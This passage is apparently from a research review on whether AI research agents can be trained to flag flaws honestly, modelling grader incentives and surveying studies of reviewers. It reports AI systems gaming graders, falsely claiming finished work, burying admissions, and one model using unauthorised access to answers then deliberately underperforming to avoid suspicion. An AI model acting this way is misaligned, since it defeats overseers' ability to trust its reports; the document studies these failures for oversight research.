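Requirements of this kind can change what agents write down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compared an ordinary planning agent with one that had to record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and beliefs. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its stated beliefs from the results. The other agent went through the full cycle, from hypotheses to updated beliefs. This suggests that agents may not keep such records unless required to, but an agent can record its beliefs without finding the premises behind them.

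Few experiments appear to train models to list the untested assumptions in their research or measure how well they do it. Symposium is a specification with invented examples, not an experiment. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), a related study, had models state their assumptions, and human annotators rated the quality of these above 3.7 out of 5 on average for every model. This is some evidence that models can state assumptions plausibly, but an assumption about a conversation is easier for an annotator to judge than one about an experiment.

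Stating an assumption may also do little to change what an agent does next. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites findings that models often point out an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answer as if it weren't there. It also cites findings that agents that name a risk often go ahead anyway.

Training is difficult because the grader has to identify missing assumptions. Rewarding the number of assumptions stated would encourage lists too long to use. The agent's own record could help in some cases. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives a judge model a checklist for finding places where an agent made a guess, for example after failing to open a file, and later treated it as a fact. A developer could use such a judge to reward an agent for declaring these guesses. However, the record won't show a premise that the agent never considered.

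Training examples could also come from finished research whose premises other people later tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects completed after a model's training data ends, because the developer knows the answers and they are not in that data. For example, a developer could show an agent the first year's results from *Identical Runs, Different Results*, and reward it for identifying the premise that failed and proposing a test on a later year. However, the agent would learn only from premises that someone had managed to test, and a safety assessment may depend on premises that nobody can test before the system is in use.

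## How optimisation can empty a flag of information

Developers train an agent to produce flags by rewarding the ones a grader accepts. If the grader makes mistakes, training can move the flags towards what the grader accepts and away from the truth, until they are only for show.

### Confidence that predicts the grader

A Brier penalty teaches a model to state the probability of whatever event decides the penalty. In the RLCR experiments, that event was a match with an answer key, but for a new research paper it would usually be the grader's approval.

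Suppose half of an agent's papers are sound. The grader passes all of these and also 60% of the flawed ones, so it passes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the papers. If the agent can't tell its sound papers from its flawed ones, it maximises its reward by stating 80% confidence in every paper. The agent will then look perfectly calibrated in the grader's records, although only half of its papers are sound.

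More generally, let p be the probability that a paper is sound and f the share of flawed papers that the grader passes. The best confidence to state is q = p + (1 − p)f. With f at 60%, this gives:

| Probability that the paper is sound | Best confidence to state |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

Nearly all of these figures are too high, but they are in the right order, so the agent's confidence still helps a reviewer decide what to check first. A developer who knew f could also correct them, since p = (q − f)/(1 − f). To estimate f, somebody would have to examine a sample of papers more thoroughly than the grader does.

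The correction stops working once the agent learns which flaws the grader misses. Suppose that, of 100 papers, 50 are sound, 20 contain a gap that the grader always notices and 30 contain a statistical slip that it never notices. The grader again passes 80. An agent that can tell the groups apart scores highest by stating 0% for the papers with gaps and 100% for the rest, including the 30 with slips. Its discrimination is 0.70 (counting ties as half), although it knew enough to reach 1.

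Further training could improve the papers but make the flags worse. If the agent learns to repair the 20 visible gaps, 70 papers are sound but the grader passes all 100, so the agent scores best by giving every paper 100% confidence. Discrimination then falls to 0.5, and the developer can't use the agent's confidence to find the 30 papers that are still flawed. If training also concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, confidence fitted to the same reviewers' verdicts will give no warning of those errors.

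### When it pays to admit a flaw

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, which gives up to 0.76 for the proof and up to 0.24 for a self-critique that agrees with the verifier, has a similar weakness. Suppose the generator knows that its proof has a fatal flaw it can't repair. The verifier catches the flaw with probability c and scores the proof 0; otherwise it scores the proof 1. If the self-critique gets a perfect quality mark either way, the rewards are:

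| The generator's self-critique | Verifier catches the flaw | Verifier misses it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24c + 0.76(1 − c) |
| Calls the proof sound | 0 | 1 | 1 − c |

Admitting the flaw earns 0.24(2c − 1) more on average than denying it, where c is the chance that the verifier catches the flaw. Admitting it is therefore better only if c is above 50%. When c is 90%, an admission earns 0.29 and a denial 0.10. When c is 20%, an admission earns 0.66 and a denial 0.80.

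Shao and colleagues say their reward favours admitting errors over falsely claiming correctness, but this is true only of flaws the verifier usually catches. The reward favours denying the other flaws, which are the ones a reader most needs the generator to flag.

Equal quality marks for admissions and denials are also a generous assumption. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, but it might mistake a real, subtle flaw for an imaginary one. If an admission gets an average mark of 0.5 and a denial gets 1, admitting the flaw brings a higher expected reward only when the verifier catches it more than two thirds of the time.

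The design helps honesty by having the verifier score the proof without reading the self-critique, so admitting a flaw can't lower the proof's score. If the verifier read the critique first, admitting the flaw would guarantee a reward of 0.24, while denying it would still earn 1 − c on average, where c is the verifier's chance of finding the flaw unaided. Admitting it would then earn more on average only if c were above 76%.

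A developer can also raise the chance of detection by running the verifier several times and counting any confirmed fault. If each check has an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, two checks together have a 51% chance. If each check has only a 10% chance, it takes seven to reach about the same level. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier cannot detect the flaw, and checks by copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

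These sums show what earns the most reward, not what a model will learn. The generator could exploit the weakness only if it knew about a flaw and predicted that the verifier would miss it. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator started each round as a copy of the verifier, so it probably did not know about many of the flaws the verifier would miss. The incentive to deny known flaws matters more when the agent is better than its grader at finding them.

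### Forms of performative flag

The simplest performative flag is a general caution that appears in every paper. It raises the score if the grader marks down papers that have no limitations section but doesn't check whether the section fits the work. Kaddour and colleagues observed similarly uninformative doubt when they told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs. But that doubt came from a prompt, not from training, and it is a conjecture that rewarding flags would produce uniform hedging in research papers. The closest result from training is confidence reward hacking, in which models gave deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

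An agent could also list trivial faults instead of a serious one. If the grader rewards each fault it can confirm, pointing out ten unclear graph labels earns a higher reward than raising one objection to the experiment's design. Two models trained to critique other people's work showed part of this pattern. OpenAI's bug finder made many trivial complaints, and PaperCritic kept to safe points when its reward gave no credit for coverage.

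An agent might confess small faults in its own paper to draw attention away from a large one. This is still conjecture, but a model has already adjusted how flawed its work looked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card reporting that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

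Third, a model could disclose a problem where readers will easily miss it. A judge model that reads the whole paper may give full credit for a sentence in an appendix, which a busy developer who reads only the abstract won't see. Agents have written disclosures like this, such as when Claude Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in Epoch AI's study. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists downplaying issues among the things that current systems routinely do to score well. It is unknown whether rewarding disclosure would make agents bury more of their admissions.

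The agent might instead avoid looking for faults that it would have to report. Suppose an agent always reports the faults it finds, and the grader scores papers as in the earlier example of the skipped models, so a sound paper gets 1 point, a paper with an admitted fault gets 0.4 and a paper with an unmentioned fault gets 0.8 on average. If half the papers have a serious fault and the agent never looks, it averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it searches thoroughly and can't repair anything it finds, it averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Searching raises its average score only if it can repair more than two thirds of the faults.

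In this example, every statement the agent makes is honest, but training still discourages it from looking for faults to report. Lee and colleagues found that weak searches are common in practice. However, nobody has shown that agents learned to search weakly because finding faults lowered their reward, and carelessness would leave the same records.

### Do models learn to side with the grader?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on questions about long texts, and 18 points more likely on programming tasks. The experiment did not test flags, but a convincing account of an answer's weaknesses could mislead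 people in the same way.

A model that follows its grader is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developers, because graders usually reward what developers want. For example, an honest model and a model that seeks approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

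The researchers made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. According to one copy's documents, an automatic grader rewards a compact way of writing lists in code, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the compact style. A copy that serves its users should choose the style its documents attribute to users, while one that seeks reward should choose the style attributed to the grader. The researchers used training documents to make the preferences part of the model's background knowledge, because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

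Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a single RL run without safety training. They tested three neutral coding-style choices on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The balance between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

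Another test, this one of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
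|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the other snapshot when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Its 87% was also close to the rate before it read any documents. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

The result suggests that a developer who rewards flags may get honest disclosure from a heavily trained model. But that honesty may depend on the model predicting a reward, and it could disappear when no grader will check the work or when the model predicts that the grader will prefer a clean result.

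Several checks support the method. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party, the method generally identified the right one, although the result was weaker for the model trained to please users. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the gap in coding style in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points to 86. In a similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

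The evidence is still narrow. The o3 snapshots had no safety training, and such training might have weakened the tendency. The invented documents might also have favoured the grader in a way nobody noticed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL, and did not reproduce the effect. That was a course project on one model, but its result is a reason not to assume that all RL makes models side with the grader.

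Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal its attention to the grader. In tests designed to bring out this tendency, the two o3 snapshots discussed the grader in 30–32% of their records but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

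The tendency may also be hard to remove. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the grader correctly gets the same reward as one that does the right thing for its own sake, so training does not reinforce the second more than the first. Training against a lie detector has a similar problem, because a model could pass either by becoming honest or by learning to avoid whatever the detector measures.

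### Why such habits spread

Seeking the grader's approval has an advantage over most learned habits because it can earn reward on almost any task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) models mathematically the pressures that make a trait more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, reached the same hypothesis. In that model, even a strategy that was very rare at the start could become dominant if the training was varied enough.

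Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they are spread over 10 tasks, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn each task's own skills, but if they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets only 10 chances per task. Either way, it can practise a general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, in all 10,000 attempts. A simplified theory therefore predicts that more varied training favours general strategies over task-specific skills. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to train research agents with many different graders, since research is varied and the agents need varied training. However, the model would also practise general honesty on every task where the graders rewarded it.

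A trait can spread even when it doesn't cause any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. In its simulation, reward depended on each output's hidden quality, and the researchers made a trait correlate with that quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation tracked both changes closely.

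A standard limitations paragraph could spread in this way. Suppose half of an agent's papers have one and score 0.7 on average, while the rest score 0.6, because the agent happens to include the paragraph more often in its better work. If each round of training reproduces papers in proportion to their scores, the share with the paragraph rises from 50% to 0.35/0.65 = 54% after one round and, if the difference in scores persists, to 82% after ten. The paragraph was a weak sign of quality at the start, but it no longer helps readers tell better papers from worse ones once every paper has it.

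In the simulation, a trait could not increase if no output displayed it, no matter how well it would have scored. Likewise, an agent that never writes "the main result is probably wrong" will not learn to do so from reward alone. A developer might first need to train it on examples of such admissions, as in self-report fine-tuning.

### What models disclose when nobody rewards it

A model's written reasoning is a natural place to look for unprompted disclosures. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer was right. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

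*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the tests and reports that the models' rates of disclosing the hint were often below 20%. RL that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When models learned to exploit flaws in a task's reward, they usually didn't mention it in their reasoning, even though nobody had trained them to hide anything from a monitor.

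The omissions follow a pattern. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the hints that harmed its answers but fewer than 2% of those that helped. In research, helpful influences are often more important to disclose, because a reader who doesn't know about them will credit the method for their effect. The agents that selected the best of many training runs left out this kind of information.

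There is also some evidence that optimising for approval reduces disclosure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models describe the cues that influence their answers to multiple-choice questions. Reasoning models described these cues much more reliably than ordinary models did. Another experiment suggested that training with reward models, which stand in for a human judge, makes responses less faithful and may explain part of the difference. This suggests that rewarding correct answers reduces disclosure less than rewarding answers that a judge likes. However, the questions were artificial, and a cue in a prompt is much simpler than a mistake made during days of research.

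A more serious failure would be for a model to describe careful work it didn't do. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets up a task where this could be rewarded. A model receives faulty code and some visible tests, and is rewarded for passing them. It can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. A grader who read only that reasoning would think the model had found the bug.

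The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that monitoring can detect exploits that require explicit reasoning, but that models often don't mention simpler ones. An agent would probably leave traces in its reasoning if it fabricated a whole experiment, but it might not if it dropped an inconvenient result.

None of the rewards in these tests depended on disclosure, so the tests show what models do by default, not whether a model trained to disclose would stay silent. According to the survey, researchers have begun to train models to mention the cues that influence them.

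### When honesty is the easier course

OpenAI's work on confessions rests on the opposing argument that a true report is usually the easiest way to satisfy a judge that scores the report separately from the work. An agent that skipped an experiment can admit it and point to its record, but to deny it, the agent has to invent an account that survives a check. In OpenAI's letter-writing experiment, this held even with a weak judge.

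OpenAI has also found evidence that honesty can carry over from training to new situations. It used RL on realistic conversations to train traits that included honesty, epistemic humility and the ability to explain one's own thinking. Ambiguity or competing incentives in the conversations put these traits under pressure, as a disappointing research result would. If such training gives a model a general habit of honesty, the model might flag faults that no grader would have caught.

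Apollo Research is less optimistic, arguing that developers can reward behaviour and reasoning only for looking good, whether or not they are good, and that the resulting problems get worse with scale. On long, difficult tasks, misrepresenting information can improve the outcome, and training then reinforces the misrepresentation.

The two views are compatible for many faults. When the report has its own reward, training favours honesty if the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. If an agent skipped a comparison and the judge can read its record, the judge might accept an admission 98% of the time and a denial 5% of the time. Now suppose the agent has found that its questions measure politeness instead of honesty, but the judge finds the explanation hard to follow. If the judge accepts the admission 40% of the time and an assurance that the questions are valid 70%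 of the time, training favours the assurance. A separate reward doesn't help here, because the judge's error is in scoring the report itself.

Much therefore depends on what share of serious faults a judge would recognise once the agent had pointed them out. Confession researchers have mostly studied cheating and failures to follow instructions, where that share is high. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise tasks, where it may be low, so both groups could be right about their own cases.

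A developer could reward reports only on tasks where the judge is accurate and rely on the model to be equally honest elsewhere. But a model could earn the same reward by learning to report every fault it knows about or only the faults it expects the judge to confirm. These habits differ only on faults the judge can't recognise. Højmark and colleagues' late snapshot behaved more like a model with the second habit, since its honesty changed with its beliefs about the grader, but nobody had trained it to give honest reports.

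Bowkis and colleagues add that if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, a developer can't directly measure whether good behaviour carries over to it. One alternative is to break the task into parts that are easier to judge. They warn that some parts will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods don't handle parts whose errors are connected.

An experiment could still distinguish the two habits on tasks with known answers. A developer could plant several kinds of fault in an agent's materials, train the agent with a grader designed to miss one kind, and keep a full list of the faults for the final test. If training made the agent report the missed kind more often along with the rest, it would have learned something close to honesty. If the agent reported that kind less often and the others more often, it would have learned to follow the grader.

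Impossible tasks offer a simpler check, because the only accurate report is that the agent failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, according to an OpenAI figure that Bowkis and colleagues cite. A developer could train an agent to flag its faults, using a grader that can't tell the tasks are impossible, and measure this rate before and after the training.

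## How reviewers use flags and what independent checks add

Flags help by directing reviewers' attention, so their value depends on how scarce that attention is and how well the flags distinguish flawed work from sound work.

### Choosing which papers to review

Suppose a developer receives 100 papers from its agents, and 30 of them have a serious flaw. Its reviewers have time to examine 20 papers in depth, and they recognise every flaw in a paper they examine. If they choose the 20 at random, they find 20 × 0.3 = 6 flawed papers on average.

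Suppose the agents flag 60% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones. They flag 18 flawed papers and 7 sound ones, so 72% of the flagged papers are flawed. Reviewers who choose their 20 papers from those 25 find 20 × 0.72 = 14.4 flawed ones on average, more than twice as many as before. If the agents instead flag 25 papers without regard to quality, on average only 30% of the flagged papers are flawed and the reviewers find 6, as before.

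The useful flags in this example have a discrimination of 0.75, counting ties as half. That is realistic for short factual questions, where published results mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). Agents that judged finished software changes in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment scored only 0.51 to 0.58. If the agents in the example flagged 60% of the flawed papers and 40% of the sound ones, their discrimination would be 0.60. They would flag 46 papers, and reviewers who checked 20 of those would find 7.8 flawed ones on average, little better than if they had chosen papers at random.

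Real reviewers also miss flaws in papers they examine. If they recognise only a third of the flaws, they find 2 flawed papers when choosing at random and 4.8 when using the better flags. The flags still more than double the number found, but most flawed papers get through. A flag that names the suspected flaw might also help the reviewer recognise it, which a probability alone can't do.

### When unflagged work gets less scrutiny

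Flags can also change how people treat unflagged papers. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, describes a known problem called the implied truth effect. When some content carries a warning, people take the rest to be more accurate than it is.

To see how this could do harm, suppose somebody skims every paper that doesn't get an in-depth review and catches half of the flawed ones. Without flags, the in-depth reviews find 6 flawed papers, skimming finds 12 of the other 24, and 12 get through. The table shows what happens when the agents flag 25 papers and readers either keep skimming the unflagged ones or stop.

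| Flags | Flawed papers that get through if skimming continues | If readers stop skimming unflagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – |
| On 60% of flawed and 10% of sound papers | 7.8 | 13.8 |
| On 25 papers regardless of quality | 12 | 23.3 |

The useful flags leave 12 flawed papers unflagged. If nobody skims those, all 12 get through, along with half of the 3.6 flagged ones that reviewers had no time to examine. That total of 13.8 is higher than it would be with no flags. The flags reduce harm only if skimming still catches more than 15% of the flaws in unflagged papers. Performative flags are far more dangerous, because they nearly double the number of flawed papers that get through once readers trust the unflagged ones.

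Breast screening provides real figures on a similar choice, although the AI there judges patients' scans and not its own work. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates what would happen if radiologists stopped reading the scans that an AI had ruled out. Those 85,220 scans included 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141 in ordinary practice. The scans they would still read included 66 cancers that they had missed. Even if they found 70% of these by reading more carefully, they would miss 95 more cancers overall. A health service might accept that in return for reading 85,220 fewer scans, but it would need to know how many more cancers it would miss.

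A developer can measure how many flaws the agents leave unflagged by spending a few in-depth reviews per batch on unflagged papers, over many batches. Reviewing only flagged papers can't provide this information. In the example, only 16% of the unflagged papers are flawed, so moving four of the 20 reviews to them means finding about 2.2 fewer flawed papers per batch.

### Whether readers heed stated doubt

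How much people rely on an AI's answer depends strongly on its wording. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's" and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". They relied on answers beginning with the neutral "I would answer it's" 68% of the time, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's", so they treated an answer with no stated doubt as a fairly confident one.

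Reacting to doubt is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some groups, half of the AI's answers contained a hedge, placed at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

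People who saw no hedges were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who saw hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", led to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. People without the AI did as well as anyone, at 74.2%. An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

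| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer, in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Answer without a hedge, in the same group | 92.2% | 43.6% |

This group showed no sign of an implied truth effect. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers were also better at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, against 33.0% for people who saw no hedges at all), so the hedges seem to have made them warier in general. For people who saw impersonal hedges, the figure was 32.8%, about the same as with no hedges.

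General wariness helped because the AI was unreliable. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, hedging at random would lower overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 74% of the time. The first-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. This gives a company a commercial reason to avoid the wording that helped most.

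Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. People read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The three models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78, but the readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information did not reach them. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a long research paper could have the same effect on its reviewers.

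When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates improved in both calibration and discrimination. But the readers' own answers did not become more accurate, because they rarely knew enough to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is of limited use to a reader who has no way to find the correct answer, but it is more useful to a reviewer who can inspect an agent's files and rerun an experiment.

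Readers may also treat flags as a substitute for checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs hard medical questions, along with links and a search tool for checking the AI's answers. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

| Scores shown | People's accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
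|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers, yet they checked less, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. Scores for each word increased agreement with the AI. The level of detail may not explain all of this, since the model was often overconfident when wrong and each kind of score was computed and displayed differently. Still, more detailed flags did not make readers more careful, which raises doubts about methods such as LoVeC that attach a confidence to every sentence.

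*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which confidence labels and sources had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Interviews with eight users suggest one reason why labels have limited value. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked". A research agent that writes "60%" should therefore say what the number is the probability of.

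The explanation given with a flag may matter more than the confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI systems. An AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. This suggests that a flag is more useful when it describes a specific suspected fault than when it gives only a probability, provided the description is true.

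### Expert readers

Experts are also swayed by AI advice, even when they could have reached the right answer alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

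Showing uncertainty does not reliably stop reviewers from trusting wrong AI outputs. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged an AI's classifications of blood cells with an uncertainty score beside each one. They agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study is very small and has no matching figure for judgments made without scores, so it can't show whether the scores helped.

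Showing uncertainty can raise trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they were shown the uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster review helps only if physicians catch at least as many errors, which neither trust nor speed measures. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, experts were instead less confident in their decisions when they saw the uncertainty. A change in trust, in either direction, is therefore poor evidence that a flag has worked.

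Experts' confidence is not a reliable guide either. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

Readers can also dismiss a correct warning. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 1,760 readings in which a human expert read a scan after an AI had marked anything suspicious. The experts missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had marked but they dismissed. Better handling of warnings could have caught at most those 13. Catching the other 32, which the AI had not marked, would have required a better AI or readers who searched the unmarked areas more successfully.

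These experts judged single images or cases, often in under a minute. A reviewer of a research paper has more time and can ask for files, but an error could be in many more places.

### AI reviewers

Developers can relieve overloaded reviewers by having other models read the work, but an AI reviewer usually starts from the agent's own account. In Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, separate AI reviewers gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work, especially when they were told not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had asked them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

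AI reviewers also often accepted skipped work because the agent had documented it as a limitation. In these cases an accurate flag makes the outcome worse, because the reviewer might have insisted on the missing work if the agent hadn't listed it. A developer could avoid this by giving the reviewer the original instructions and having it check whether each stated limitation is work the agent was asked to do.

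Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings sometimes had surprisingly little relation to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Choosing the best of several runs by these ratings could therefore favour the ones that cheated. Reviews were more reliable when the instructions named the kind of cheating to look for. They were sometimes less critical when the working agent launched the reviewer, because the agent tended to write milder instructions. Newer models may behave better, but the developer should still write the reviewer's instructions, which takes little effort, rather than leave them to the agent under review.

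A verifier also needs separate evidence to be independent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested AI verifiers that saw the same tool output as the agent they were checking. Half of the 80 tool messages contained a disclosure that the researchers had left out of the other half. For example, if a search tool stopped after 20 results and reported only that it found 20 documents, an agent would conclude that the archive holds 20, and a verifier reading the same message would agree. When the researchers supplied the missing information, the verifiers reversed most of their verdicts, with a partial exception for messages about provenance. The agents also overclaimed much less in most of the tests. A more honest agent or a stricter verifier would not have fixed the problem, because both relied on the same incomplete evidence.

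Some faults are hard to confirm even with the right evidence. *One note in three* (2026) had a verification panel check suspected errors in clinical notes written by AI. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected errors in doses and other measured values and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Many of the suspected omissions may have been false alarms. But the three least-confirmed categories all required judging what the note should have contained or how firmly it should have stated something, whereas checking a dose only requires comparing two numbers. Similarly, the only planted errors that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed were deletions.

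Finding a fault does not ensure that anyone repairs it. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* responded to criticism with caveats, and lack of money does not explain this, because both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool showed nearly all the same failings. For an AI review to reduce harm, someone therefore has to decide which objections the agent must resolve and which it may merely disclose.

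### Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

Some checks compare a report with evidence that the agent's wording can't change. OverclaimBench, for example, compared claims of a complete review with a record of the files each agent had opened. Other checks need only the paper. *Beyond fabrication* describes the GRIM test, which finds averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported average of 3.47 can't be right. The program statcheck recalculates significance levels from the other statistics in a paper. It found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers when it was run on about 250,000 psychology results.

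Such tests can't detect a real number attached to the wrong experiment, which was the most common kind of unsupported number in agents' papers. *Beyond fabrication* therefore introduces a checker that tries to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. The checker has three steps, none of which uses a language model.

1. The checker collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and looks for matching values in the agent's result files. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number written there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
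2. For each match, it compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words in the two sets combined and B is the number in the paper's set.
3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values. For 0.4583, these include 0.4573 and 0.4593. The checker certifies the original number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false value.

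Suppose the paper's sentence has 9 relevant words and the label in the file has 4. If they share 3, there are 10 different words between them, and the score is 3/√(10 × 9) = 0.32, which is high enough for the checker to certify the number. If they share only 1, there are 12 different words, and the score is 1/√(12 × 9) = 0.10, which is too low.

In one paper, the reported value 0.8749 matched a file entry labelled as the same kind of entropy, so the checker certified it. In another, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting rather than a result, so the checker did not certify it. The false values in the third step guard against coincidental matches. The checker accepted 18.9% of deliberately wrong numbers without them and 1.3% with them.

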